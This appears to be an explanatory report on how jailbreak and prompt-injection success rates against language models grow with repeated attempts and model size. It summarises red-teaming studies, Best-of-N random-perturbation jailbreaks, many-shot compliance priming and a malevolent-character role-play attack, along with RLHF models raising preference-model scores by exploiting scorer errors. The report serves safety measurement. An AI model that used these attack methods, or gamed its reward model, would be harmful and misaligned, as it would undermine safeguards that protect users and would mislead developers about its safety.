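# How red-team attack success changes with the number of attempts and the size of the model

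## Red teaming, attack success and the ways of counting effort

Red teaming means trying to make an AI model behave harmfully in order to find, measure or fix its failures. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers give these models safety training, which is any training meant to make a model refuse or avoid harmful output, and red teamers try to get the harmful output anyway. An input that gets past the training is called a jailbreak. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) include the fix in red teaming. People or automated methods probe the model, and the developer then updates it to avoid the harmful outputs they found.

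A single jailbreak is enough to prove that a model can fail. But red teams increasingly report the share of harmful requests on which they succeeded, and readers use that number to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new defence works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many such comparisons are not valid, partly because the red teams made unequal efforts. This matters because a model that resists one attempt at a request may comply on the 400th.

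### Attackers and attempts

Attackers can be members of the public, specialists or models. Ganguli and colleagues recruited crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, employed experienced red teamers, most of whom had already tested at least three leading models before release. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a model that OpenAI trained to carry out attacks. They tested it on scenarios from a 2025 competition in prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the target reads, such as a web page. Against GPT-5.1, it found more working attacks than the human contestants had, though people may still find kinds of attack that it would miss.

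An attempt is one try at a request and produces one response. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, break it into steps. The attacker starts with a request for one harmful thing, often taken from a public benchmark such as HarmBench, and turns it into an attack. The model under attack, called the target, produces a response, which a judge, either a person or a program, scores as a success or a failure. Every step is partly random, since the attacker may write a different attack next time, the target's wording varies, and even an automated judge can give a different score on a second run.

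The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than anything else. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that put the request into a language with little training data. The attacks succeeded on 96.0% of requests when the judge only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but on 2.7% when a language model scored whether the response was specific and convincing. On one of the three targets, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

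Ganguli and colleagues recorded a whole conversation, rather than a single response, as one attempt. Most conversations ran from one to four turns, and the crowdworker saw two alternative responses at each turn, so a four-turn attempt gave the target model eight chances to fail.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of requests on which the attacker succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is misleading because it suggests a share of attacks. If an attacker makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests and gets exactly one harmful response to 25 of them and none to the rest, the ASR is 50%, although 4,975 of the 5,000 responses were harmless. The name should therefore include the number of attempts. ASR@N is the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, and ASR@1 is the share on which a single attempt succeeds.

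Some comparisons of jailbreak methods leave out N, the number of attempts per request, even when it differs greatly between the methods. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 comparison on Llama 2 in which one method had a success rate of 89% and another had 31%. The first method drew 392 responses to each request and needed only one of them to succeed, while the second drew a single response.

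Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one is stronger can depend on what that number is. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, gave eleven attacks the same number of calls to each target. Against Llama 3.1 8B, a method that uses a second model to refine its prompts had a higher success rate at five calls (60.5%) than Best-of-N (43.5%), which keeps resubmitting a request with small random changes. At 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini within 15 attempts.

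A single ASR also doesn't show how much effort each success took within the limit. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success counts the same whether it took one query or the entire budget, and proposes giving less weight to successes that took more steps.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Why should repetition matter so much? Take one request, and suppose that each attempt at it succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The attacker needs only one success, so

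probability of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table works this out for a request that yields once in a hundred tries and for one that yields once in a thousand.

| Attempts (N) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 90 | 60% | 9% |
| 400 | 98% | 33% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

The target doesn't change as the number of attempts, N, grows. Each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attacker is more likely to succeed at least once only because there are more attempts. If p is small and N equals 1/p, the chance of at least one success is about 63%.

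The formula can also be used to estimate the success rate of a single attempt from the rate over several. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when given 10 attempts. If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have had about a 7% chance of success. A tester who tried everything only once would have reported that lower figure, which makes the safeguards look stronger.

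Sophisticated attackers learn from refusals, so their attempts are not independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that near-duplicate attempts, independently varied attempts and attempts that adapt to earlier responses produce different curves. Wallace and colleagues measured part of this difference by giving the same attacking model the same number of calls to a target in two arrangements. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see what had happened and revise than when it started each attempt afresh, and the advantage was greatest at large numbers of calls. Requests also differ in p, so a benchmark average need not follow the formula for any single value of p.

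A judge's errors accumulate over repeated attempts, just as the attacker's chances of success do. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless responses as successful attacks, a request that the target never answers has a 60% chance of being counted as a success within 90 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests, unaltered, 100 times to the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. ASR@100 was 100% with the judge that looked for refusal phrases, 50% with the language model as judge, and roughly 42% when a person read the responses. Almost none of these requests had succeeded on a single attempt, so repeated attempts did raise the success rate, but more than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase judge were errors.

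### What "more red teaming" can mean

So far effort has meant attempts. In practice a team that wants to try harder has several things it can increase:

- It can make more attempts at the same request, which raises N in the formula.
- It can try more requests. This gives a better estimate of the ASR and more chances of hitting a weak spot, but does nothing to the odds on any one request.
- It can allow more turns, so that the attacker builds up to the harmful request over a conversation. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) sets separate limits on the number of strategies an attacker may try and the number of turns within each.
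- It can spend more computing, which researchers often express in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a computer performs.
- It can pay for more expert hours. Li and colleagues gave each red teamer up to 30 minutes per request, and spent 240 hours in total on a separate set of biology questions.
- It can use a more capable attacker, whether a more skilled person or a better model.

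These measures of effort do not convert into one another at any fixed rate. He and colleagues object to adding everything up in FLOP because outsiders cannot observe the computing inside a commercial model, and because calls to the target also use up quotas and may get the attacker's account suspended. They count calls to the target and calls to the attacking model separately. The automated attack that needed the fewest target calls, about four per request on average, relied heavily on the attacking model to rewrite its prompts. Human and automated effort are even harder to compare. Human testing is expensive at scale, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second*, while a program can repeat itself for little more than the price of the computing, so a hundred human attempts and a hundred automated ones are not the same amount of effort.

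A case from 2024 shows how poorly results on one kind of effort can predict results on another. Cygnet was a commercial defence built on Llama 3 8B, and automated attacks had an ASR of 0% in its developers' own tests. Li and colleagues then let their red teamers attack it through an ordinary chat window, with as many turns as they liked within the time limit. The red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 HarmBench requests, and a successful attack took 16.5 minutes on average. The two percentages come from different set-ups, and Li and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. The change in ranking is more informative, since Cygnet had looked stronger against automated attacks than a rival defence did, but the red teamers broke Cygnet more often.

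Humans do not always have the advantage they had in that experiment, given the results of OpenAI's trained attacker on the competition scenarios two years later. But Cygnet's developers would have learned very little about what a patient person could do by running more automated attempts of the older kind.

### Size, capability and safety training

Target models also differ in size, capability and safety training, which are easy to confuse. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Capability is how well the model scores on benchmarks of skill and knowledge. Safety training varies in amount and kind. A recent model can outscore a much larger one from a few years earlier, and a developer can give two models of equal size very different safety training.

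In released products the three usually rise together, which makes before-and-after comparisons hard to interpret. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI has trained each production model since GPT-5.2 against attacks from progressively stronger red-teaming models. If a later model proves harder to break, the cause may be this training, the model's greater ability to recognise an attack, or something else that changed between releases. Nguyen and colleagues face the same difficulty with their three small open models. Attacks succeeded most often against Vicuna, whichever judge they used, but the models differ in design, training and settings, and the researchers decline to say why Vicuna did worst.

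Researchers can separate the effect of model size from other differences between models by varying one thing at a time. Ganguli and colleagues did this in an early experiment in 2022, testing four types of model with different safety measures at each of three sizes. Comparing two sizes from the same family, as He and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 and with OpenAI's gpt-oss, removes some of the other differences, though the two models may still have had different safety training.

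### Power laws and why researchers want one

A power law is a relation of the form y = aN^(−b). Taking logarithms gives log y = log a − b log N, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent b sets how steeply the line falls, and the intercept, log a, is its height at N = 1.

ASR itself cannot follow a rising power law for long, because it stops at 100%. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, therefore worked with the negative logarithm of ASR, which is large when success is rare and shrinks towards zero as success approaches 100%. On the models of that year they found that it fell roughly as a power law:

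−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

In an invented example with a = 3 and b = 0.3, ASR@1 is 5%. Every tenfold increase in N halves −log(ASR), so ASR rises to 22% at 10 attempts, 47% at 100, 69% at 1,000 and 83% at 10,000. This rise is much slower than the one given by the formula for a single request when p is 0.01. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to averaging over requests of very unequal difficulty.

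The constants a and b matter to a defender in different ways. Suppose a new defence doubles a from 3 to 6 and leaves b at 0.3. ASR@1 drops from 5% to about 0.2%, but an attacker can return to the original 5% by making ten times as many attempts. A defence that lowers b makes every further increase in effort raise the success rate by less.

A straight-line trend is mainly useful for forecasting. If the points from a small test fall on a straight line, a researcher can extend it to predict the success rate at an untested budget. Hughes and colleagues used 1,000 attempts per request to predict the result of 10,000. Measuring that result directly for their 159 requests would require generating and judging up to 1.59 million responses from each model. Feng and colleagues say direct measurement at large N is often prohibitively expensive. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong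 and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. Developers would like to know before release what behaviors will appear at that scale.

### The questions

All of this depends on the line staying straight, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success under Best-of-N follows a clean power law. How does ASR@N rise on the models that have been tested, and how far beyond the data are forecasts reliable? With safety training held fixed, are larger models harder or easier to attack? How much does attack success depend on the attacker's ability relative to the target's? Does further safety training lower attack success by an amount that a developer could predict, or does it help mainly against attacks like the ones in the training? Is the number of hours an expert needs to break a leading model increasing?

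## The 2022 Anthropic experiment on model size and safety training

In August 2022, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an experiment that tested whether larger models are harder to attack. Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on twelve models, covering four types at three sizes each. According to the paper's abstract, larger models were harder to red-team if they had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while the other three types showed no trend with size.

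The attacks took place between November 2021 and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the largest model had 52 billion parameters, so the numbers are out of date. The headline finding is also stronger than the evidence supports, because of how the models worked and how the team measured success.

### The attackers and their task

The attackers were 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, a freelancing site. Each worker held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it say offensive or harmful things. The instructions listed a few example topics, but workers could choose their own, and they wrote a short description of their plan before starting. The researchers asked them to be creative, keep to one topic per conversation and avoid obvious profanity. Workers completed conversations in sets of five, usually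 on five different topics, and those on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 per set.

At every turn, the worker chose whichever of two responses they found more harmful and continued the conversation from it. Anthropic used these choices as data to build two of the safety measures in the experiment.

Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking. The number of attacks differed greatly between models.

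| Type of model | 2.7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,151 | 2,587 | 1,414 |
| Prompted | 2,044 | 2,174 | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | 1,445 | 1,263 | 1,273 |
| RLHF | 2,498 | 2,292 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model received nearly half of all the attacks because the team needed those conversations as training data.

### How the four types of model worked

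All four types started from the same general language models, which continue whatever text they receive and have no particular tendency to behave like an assistant.

The **plain** model had no safety measure and served as the control. The team placed one example conversation before the worker's first message so that the model would continue the text as a dialogue.

The **prompted** model received fourteen example conversations in which the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. None shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, according to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the earlier Anthropic paper that describes the prompt. Any extra resistance to attack therefore had to come from the model generalising from these examples.

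Rejection sampling and RLHF both depend on a further model, called a preference model, which reads a conversation and gives the latest response a score. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how Anthropic trained it on the crowdworkers' choices. The difference between two scores predicts which response people will prefer:

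probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to win. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Only differences between scores matter, so a score of −2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other responses. The training data included choices about helpfulness as well as harm, because a model can avoid all harm by refusing to help with anything. Ganguli and colleagues nevertheless call the output a harmlessness score, with higher scores for less harmful responses.

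In **rejection sampling**, the prompted model writes sixteen responses at each turn, the preference model ranks them, and the worker sees only the top two. Here, repeated sampling helps the defender. Suppose each response to some message has an independent 50% chance of being harmful, and the preference model ranks the responses perfectly. The worker sees a harmful response only if at least fifteen of the sixteen are harmful, which happens about once in 3,900 turns. If each response has a 90% chance of being harmful, this happens about half the time. The actual protection is weaker because real preference models make mistakes, and the method takes more computation than generating a single response.

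**RLHF** does that extra computation during training. The prompted model writes responses to many prompts, the preference model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the prompted model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The finished model needs to write only one response per prompt. Ganguli and colleagues expected it to behave much like rejection sampling because both methods favor responses that the preference model scores highly.

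Ganguli and colleagues paired every model with a preference model of the same size. The RLHF model with 2.7 billion parameters learned from a preference model with 2.7 billion, and the largest learned from one with 52 billion. They describe the pairing for rejection sampling as arbitrary, and they used the same pairing for RLHF.

### Two measures of success

At the end of each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, with more at 0 than at 4, and workers reported success about 35% of the time.

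The team also computed a harmlessness score for each conversation. The preference model scored each of the assistant's responses given the conversation up to that point, and the team kept the lowest score. Using the mean instead made little difference to the results, which is reassuring because the minimum tends to fall as a conversation gets longer, even if the assistant's behaviour stays the same.

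Both measures are averages over conversations on whatever topics the workers chose, not attack success rates over a fixed set of requests. Conversations that workers rated as more successful tended to have lower harmlessness scores. But scores varied widely among conversations with the same rating, so Ganguli and colleagues reported both measures.

### What the team found

The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model, including those trained with RLHF. This surprised the team, because its earlier work had typically found that larger models produced more toxic text.

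Harmlessness scores for the RLHF models rose with model size, and at 52 billion parameters the RLHF model scored as well as the rejection-sampling model. Scores for the plain, prompted and rejection-sampling models stayed flat. The finding in the abstract therefore comes from the harmlessness scores alone.

Both measures, however, showed little difference between the prompted models and the plain ones, although at the largest size the plain model scored as slightly less harmful. The prompt had worked well in earlier tests on fixed lists of inputs, and Ganguli and colleagues suggest that those inputs were less adversarial than what people write in conversation. If so, the fixed tests had overstated how well the prompt worked, roughly as automated attacks later did for Cygnet.

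Rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, including by the workers' ratings. The team thought these models often avoided harm by being evasive. Bai and colleagues explain that evasion tends to score well because workers always continued from the more harmful response. The data therefore had many examples of what an assistant should not do but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal was enough to earn a good score. Earlier in the project, many RLHF models recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues expected a model trained too far in this direction to be very hard to red-team and not very helpful. A low rate of successful attacks can therefore come partly from a model that answers very little, which the workers' ratings could not penalise.

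Rejection sampling and RLHF had the best average harmlessness scores, but both still produced many conversations with very low scores. Anthropic staff who knew the RLHF model well also found a successful kind of attack that hundreds of workers had missed in thousands of attempts. When the staff asked the model to play a malevolent character, it produced offensive output. This kind of attack does not appear in the released data.

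The attacks covered some kinds of harm much better than others. Reviewers labelled the topics of 1,000 attacks on the largest prompted and RLHF models. The most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying. Among these, attacks aimed at unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, possibly because they were subtler. According to an Anthropic policy memo, red teamers also judged attacks involving misinformation to be more successful than those involving digital piracy. Nobody in the released data tried to obtain harmful computer code, even though the models had learned some Python. Some workers did ask for instructions for making weapons or drugs, but the team did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The results therefore apply mainly to offensive and unethical text, and extending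 them to dangerous technical help would be risky.

Anthropic filtered out apparent personal information and then released the attacks for others to study. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) is one of the later works that use them.

### How strong is the evidence for a size trend?

The experiment compared only three model sizes, spanning a factor of about nineteen. That is enough to detect a large effect but not to show how it changes with size. The three results could fit either a steady improvement with every doubling in size or a sudden improvement somewhere above 13 billion parameters, and these patterns would lead to very different predictions for a larger model. Researchers have since run similar comparisons across many more sizes.

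A more serious problem is that RLHF trained these models to get high scores from a preference model, and Ganguli and colleagues then used the same kind of score to measure the trend in resistance to attack. They acknowledge in a footnote that they expected RLHF models to do well on this measure by design. Some of the improvement was surely real, since the preference model had learned from people's judgments of harm. But a model can also raise its score by exploiting the preference model's mistakes, without becoming less harmful.

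Bai and colleagues tested for this directly by splitting their data in half and training one preference model on each half. They used one for RLHF and kept the other as an independent check. The two gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for RLHF gave higher scores than the independent one, so part of the apparent progress was specific to the preference model that supplied the rewards. In another test, on how helpful the models were, the preference model's predictions were well above crowdworkers' ratings, largely because the workers' conversations differed from the prompts on which the team had measured the scores.

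This could produce a trend with size, rather than just raise all the RLHF scores together, because of how the team paired the models. Bai and colleagues trained assistants of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. When each learned from a preference model of its own size, the smaller assistants eventually scored poorly with the largest preference model. Ganguli and colleagues used the same pairing. If the largest preference model also scored their conversations, the small RLHF models were at a disadvantage because they had learned from less accurate preference models, not because of their own size. In addition, the preference data came from conversations with the largest model, so the preference models had been trained on less of the kind of text that small models write.

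The flat result for rejection sampling is some evidence against this explanation. Those models also used preference models of matching size, so if better preference models were the full explanation, rejection sampling should have improved with size too. However, a preference model's mistakes have much less influence when it chooses among sixteen responses than when it is used throughout a long course of training. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the RLHF model's size from that of its preference model's size. Doing so would require training small models against the large preference model and then having people attack them.

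Alternatively, the trend may have been real but the workers' ratings too crude to show it. A worker might give a 4 to a lapse by a hard-to-attack model that would have earned a 2 from an easier one. But the same workers' ratings did show that rejection sampling was harder to attack. By harmlessness score, the largest RLHF model was just as resistant as rejection sampling, so the ratings should also have shown its advantage over the smaller RLHF models. They didn't, which suggests that the scores overstated the improvement.

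### Disagreement about what counts as success

The ratings also have problems. Ganguli and colleagues let workers decide for themselves what counted as harmful. They later asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 attacks, half on the largest prompted model and half on the largest RLHF model. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Across the three reviewers and the original attacker, kappa was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the five-point scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. The team called these levels of agreement poor to fair.

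The judgments used to train the preference model were also noisy. In a sample of about 320 comparisons covering both helpfulness and harm, Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about which response was better only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Random disagreement of this kind rarely creates a trend, and with more than a thousand attacks on every model, it should not have hidden a strong one. Systematic differences between judges are a bigger problem because they don't average out. For example, in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran an automated attack on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and gave the same responses to eight automated judges and one person. The person counted 4.2% of Llama 2's responses and 5.0% of Llama 3's as successful attacks, which is no real difference, and six of the eight judges also placed the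 models within one percentage point of each other. But OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier found fewer successes for Llama 3 (1.9%) than for Llama 2 (4.4%), although that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It missed many of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation.

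Wan and colleagues had only one human annotator, whose labels they treat as a reference point rather than the truth. Still, their result helps show how two measures of the same conversations could give different results for the effect of model size in the 2022 experiment. If a judge treats one model's typical responses differently from another's, its scores can differ between the models even when people reading the responses would find no difference.

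### A few people made most of the attacks

About 50 of the 324 workers carried out roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were consistently much better than others at eliciting responses with low harmlessness scores. If the best attackers had happened to spend more time on the small RLHF models, those models would have looked more vulnerable than they were. Random assignment makes such an imbalance unlikely with hundreds of equally active workers, but is less likely to prevent it when about 50 people carry out most of the attacks.

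Ganguli and colleagues checked for this with a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression suited to repeated measurements of the same people. The regression predicted each attack's outcome from the target's size, its type, and every combination of the two. It gave each worker a separate baseline, which compared a skilled attacker's results with that attacker's own average. It also adjusted for the worker's platform and for how harmful the planned attack sounded in the worker's description. The main results held, so neither the prolific workers nor the unusually skilled ones appear to explain the trend.

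In another version of the analysis, the team controlled for how successful workers thought their attacks had been, and the main results again held. Larger RLHF models still tended to get better harmlessness scores. This could reflect a real improvement that the workers failed to notice, but it fits equally well with RLHF having inflated the scores, so it does not resolve the disagreement between the two measures.

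A fixed baseline for each worker also can't capture changes over time. Anthropic needed attacks on the prompted model to train the preference models, which it then needed to build the rejection-sampling and RLHF models, so many of the attacks on the prompted model must have come earlier. Bai and colleagues say that the pool of workers changed during the project and probably improved in quality, and that experienced workers may have drifted towards more unusual conversations. If later attackers were better, the comparison between types of model underestimates how much rejection sampling and RLHF helped. This problem affects the comparison between sizes of RLHF model less, because all of those models had to be built after the preference models.

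### What the experiment did not vary

The experiment varied the size of the target model and the type of safety measure. It did not vary the amount of safety training within a type, which later researchers have done, or measure how attack success changes with the number of attempts at the same request.

A worker who failed on one topic usually moved on to another. Some Mechanical Turk workers reused a template and changed a word or two each time, which let them finish more conversations for the same effort, but each version was still a different request. The data contain no equivalent of sending one request a hundred times and counting the successes.

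The success rate after repeated attempts depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, so it can't be calculated from the workers' 35% success rate alone. If every request had the same 35% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time. If instead 35% of the requests always succeeded and the other 65% never did, the success rate after ten attempts would still be 35%. The 2022 data are compatible with either extreme and with everything in between, and only repeated attempts at the same requests can distinguish these possibilities.

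## How attack success rises when the same request is tried many times

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues collected the kind of data the 2022 experiment lacked. They tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench up to 10,000 times on every target model. Newer models have since replaced all of those targets, so the percentages are out of date, but tests of later models still produce similarly shaped curves.

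### Ten thousand attempts per request

The attacker was a simple program that, for each attempt, randomly changed the spelling and capitalisation of the request while keeping it readable, then sent it to the target. It ignored the target's earlier responses. GPT-4o flagged harmful responses, and the researchers then read every one it had flagged.

When the team asked once in the original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%). Its attack success rate rose to 41% after 100 varied attempts and 78% after 10,000. GPT-4o reached 50% after 100 attempts, at a cost of about $9, and 89% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused every request in its original wording but complied with about half of them by the end. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the requests that succeeded did so within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models.

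The results fit −log(ASR) = aN^(−b) well on most models. The exponent b was similar for many of them, while a varied widely, so the models differed in initial resistance but their resistance fell at similar rates as attempts increased. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28. At that value, each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −log(ASR), which implies an ASR of about 62% after 1,000 attempts. On GPT-4o, success rose slightly faster than the power law at large N. On Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, it appeared to level off, but only because of how the team handled the judge's errors.

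The published curves are smooth partly because they are averages. Hughes and colleagues ran the attack once per model, resampled the recorded successes and failures to simulate 100 runs, and plotted the mean. Their error bars therefore reflect chance variation in when successes occur, but not how the curve would change with a different set of 159 requests.

That second kind of uncertainty matters because requests differed greatly in difficulty, and their order of difficulty was similar across most models. The rank correlation between models was typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean an identical order. The exception was a version of Llama 3 with "circuit breakers", a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce something harmful. Its correlations with the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5, so it seems to have resisted different requests than they did,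 though 52% of all requests still succeeded against it within 10,000 attempts.

### Why varied attempts beat plain repetition

The rise from 0.6% to 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reflects both more attempts and varied wording. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues sent each unaltered request 500 times to the same models. Repetition alone raised the ASR, but slowly. After 500 attempts, the varied requests had an ASR of between 24% and 68% on the strongest model from each developer, 3.5 to 22 times the rate for unaltered requests.

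How much it helps to repeat an identical request depends on the target's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words. At temperature 0 the target nearly always picks the most likely word, so repeating the request hardly helped. Varied requests still succeeded at that setting. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced ASR after the full 10,000 attempts by less than one percentage point on Claude 3 Opus and by 28 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the largest drop among the text models. A developer can't remove the problem by making the target's output less random, because the attacker can randomly vary the input instead.

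Varying the request helps because some versions are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose that half of all versions succeed 20% of the time and the other half never do. An attacker who picks one version and sends it ten times has a 45% chance of at least one success, because half the time the chosen version never works. Ten attempts with ten different versions have a 65% chance. *Escaping Alignment* proves more generally that if every attempt takes the same resources, new versions are always at least as good as repeats, and the advantage grows with the spread in their chances of success.

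The rule changes if the attacker pays for computing, because the target must process each new prompt but can reuse that work for further responses to the same prompt. In the model that *Escaping Alignment* fits, the best number of responses per version of the prompt is about four when processing a prompt costs as much as writing a response, and about nine when it costs four times as much.

Hughes and colleagues also sent each successful prompt another 100 times. On average, the prompts worked again only about 20% of the time across text, images and audio. For text the average was closer to 30%, ranging from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They conclude that the method exploits randomness and does not find reliable jailbreaks.

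Some versions of a request are also more effective than others, and a long search helps to find them. If it took several hundred versions to get one success, a new version has well under a 1% chance of working, so even a 20% chance of repeating a success is far higher. That repeat rate is still low enough to make a reported jailbreak hard to confirm. If a prompt works 20% of the time, a single check will miss it four times out of five, and it takes 14 checks to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

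Random variation also combines well with other methods. Filling the start of the conversation with examples of compliance had an ASR of only 6.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when used alone. Adding these examples to random variation reduced the number of attempts needed for an ASR of 74% from about 6,000 to 274. How ASR rises with repeated attempts therefore depends as much on the attack as on the target.

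### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on newer models

Some developers now publish points from such curves in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, includes a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, which measured success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan took its attacks from a public competition among expert red teamers and kept those that had worked on several models. Most of the card's tests of repeated attempts concern prompt injection against agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, so only the shapes of the curves, not the percentages, can be compared with those for HarmBench requests.

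The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an attack success rate (ASR) for Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the ASR would have been 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. −log(ASR) fell by 64% between one attempt and ten, and by 58% between ten and 100. This is close to a power law between −log(ASR) and the number of attempts, although three points are too few to establish one.

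Attack success rates (ASR) soon fell much lower, even after many attempts. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's ASR on the Gray Swan benchmark was 0.1% after one attempt and still near zero after 100. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that ASR after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

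These are large improvements, but as Anthropic notes in the Opus 4.5 card, a benchmark of existing attacks can't measure how well a model resists new ones. Anthropic also tested Opus 4.5 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks to the target. The table gives the results without additional safeguards. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before it responds.

| Target | Task | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
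|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | Coding | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Coding | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | Coding | 0.7% | 17.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | Using a computer | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Using a computer | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard thinking | Using a computer | 0.7% | 28.6% |

In computer use, Opus 4.5 looks almost as safe with standard thinking as with extended thinking after one attack attempt, but after 200 attempts it is clearly less safe with standard thinking.

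Opus 4.6 appeared to do far worse than Opus 4.5. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, the attack success rate in a graphical interface with extended thinking rose from 17.8% after one attempt to 78.6% after 200. Additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% to 57.1%. In a coding environment, the rate was 0% after 200 attempts. Part of the difference between the two models may come from a stronger attacker, since Anthropic had responded to the 0% result for Opus 4.5 by promising to develop one.

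The number of scenarios was probably small as well. In both cards, every 200-attempt figure for computer use is a multiple of one fourteenth, as it would be if the test had 14 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic switched its safeguards on, which would be a difference of one scenario out of 14.

A figure based on 100 attempts is not necessarily an ASR@100, either. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment but reported successes as a share of all the attacks that the model encountered. This share was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with new safeguards. We can't tell from the 1.4% how many environments an attacker would break into with 100 attempts. It would be about three-quarters of them if every attempt had the same 1.4% chance of success, but very few if the successes were concentrated in a few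 environments.

### Attackers that learn from refusals

OpenAI's comparison of one attacking model with and without feedback is still the clearest evidence of how much an attacker gains from seeing its earlier failures. Most other comparisons change the whole attack, so they can't isolate the effect of feedback.

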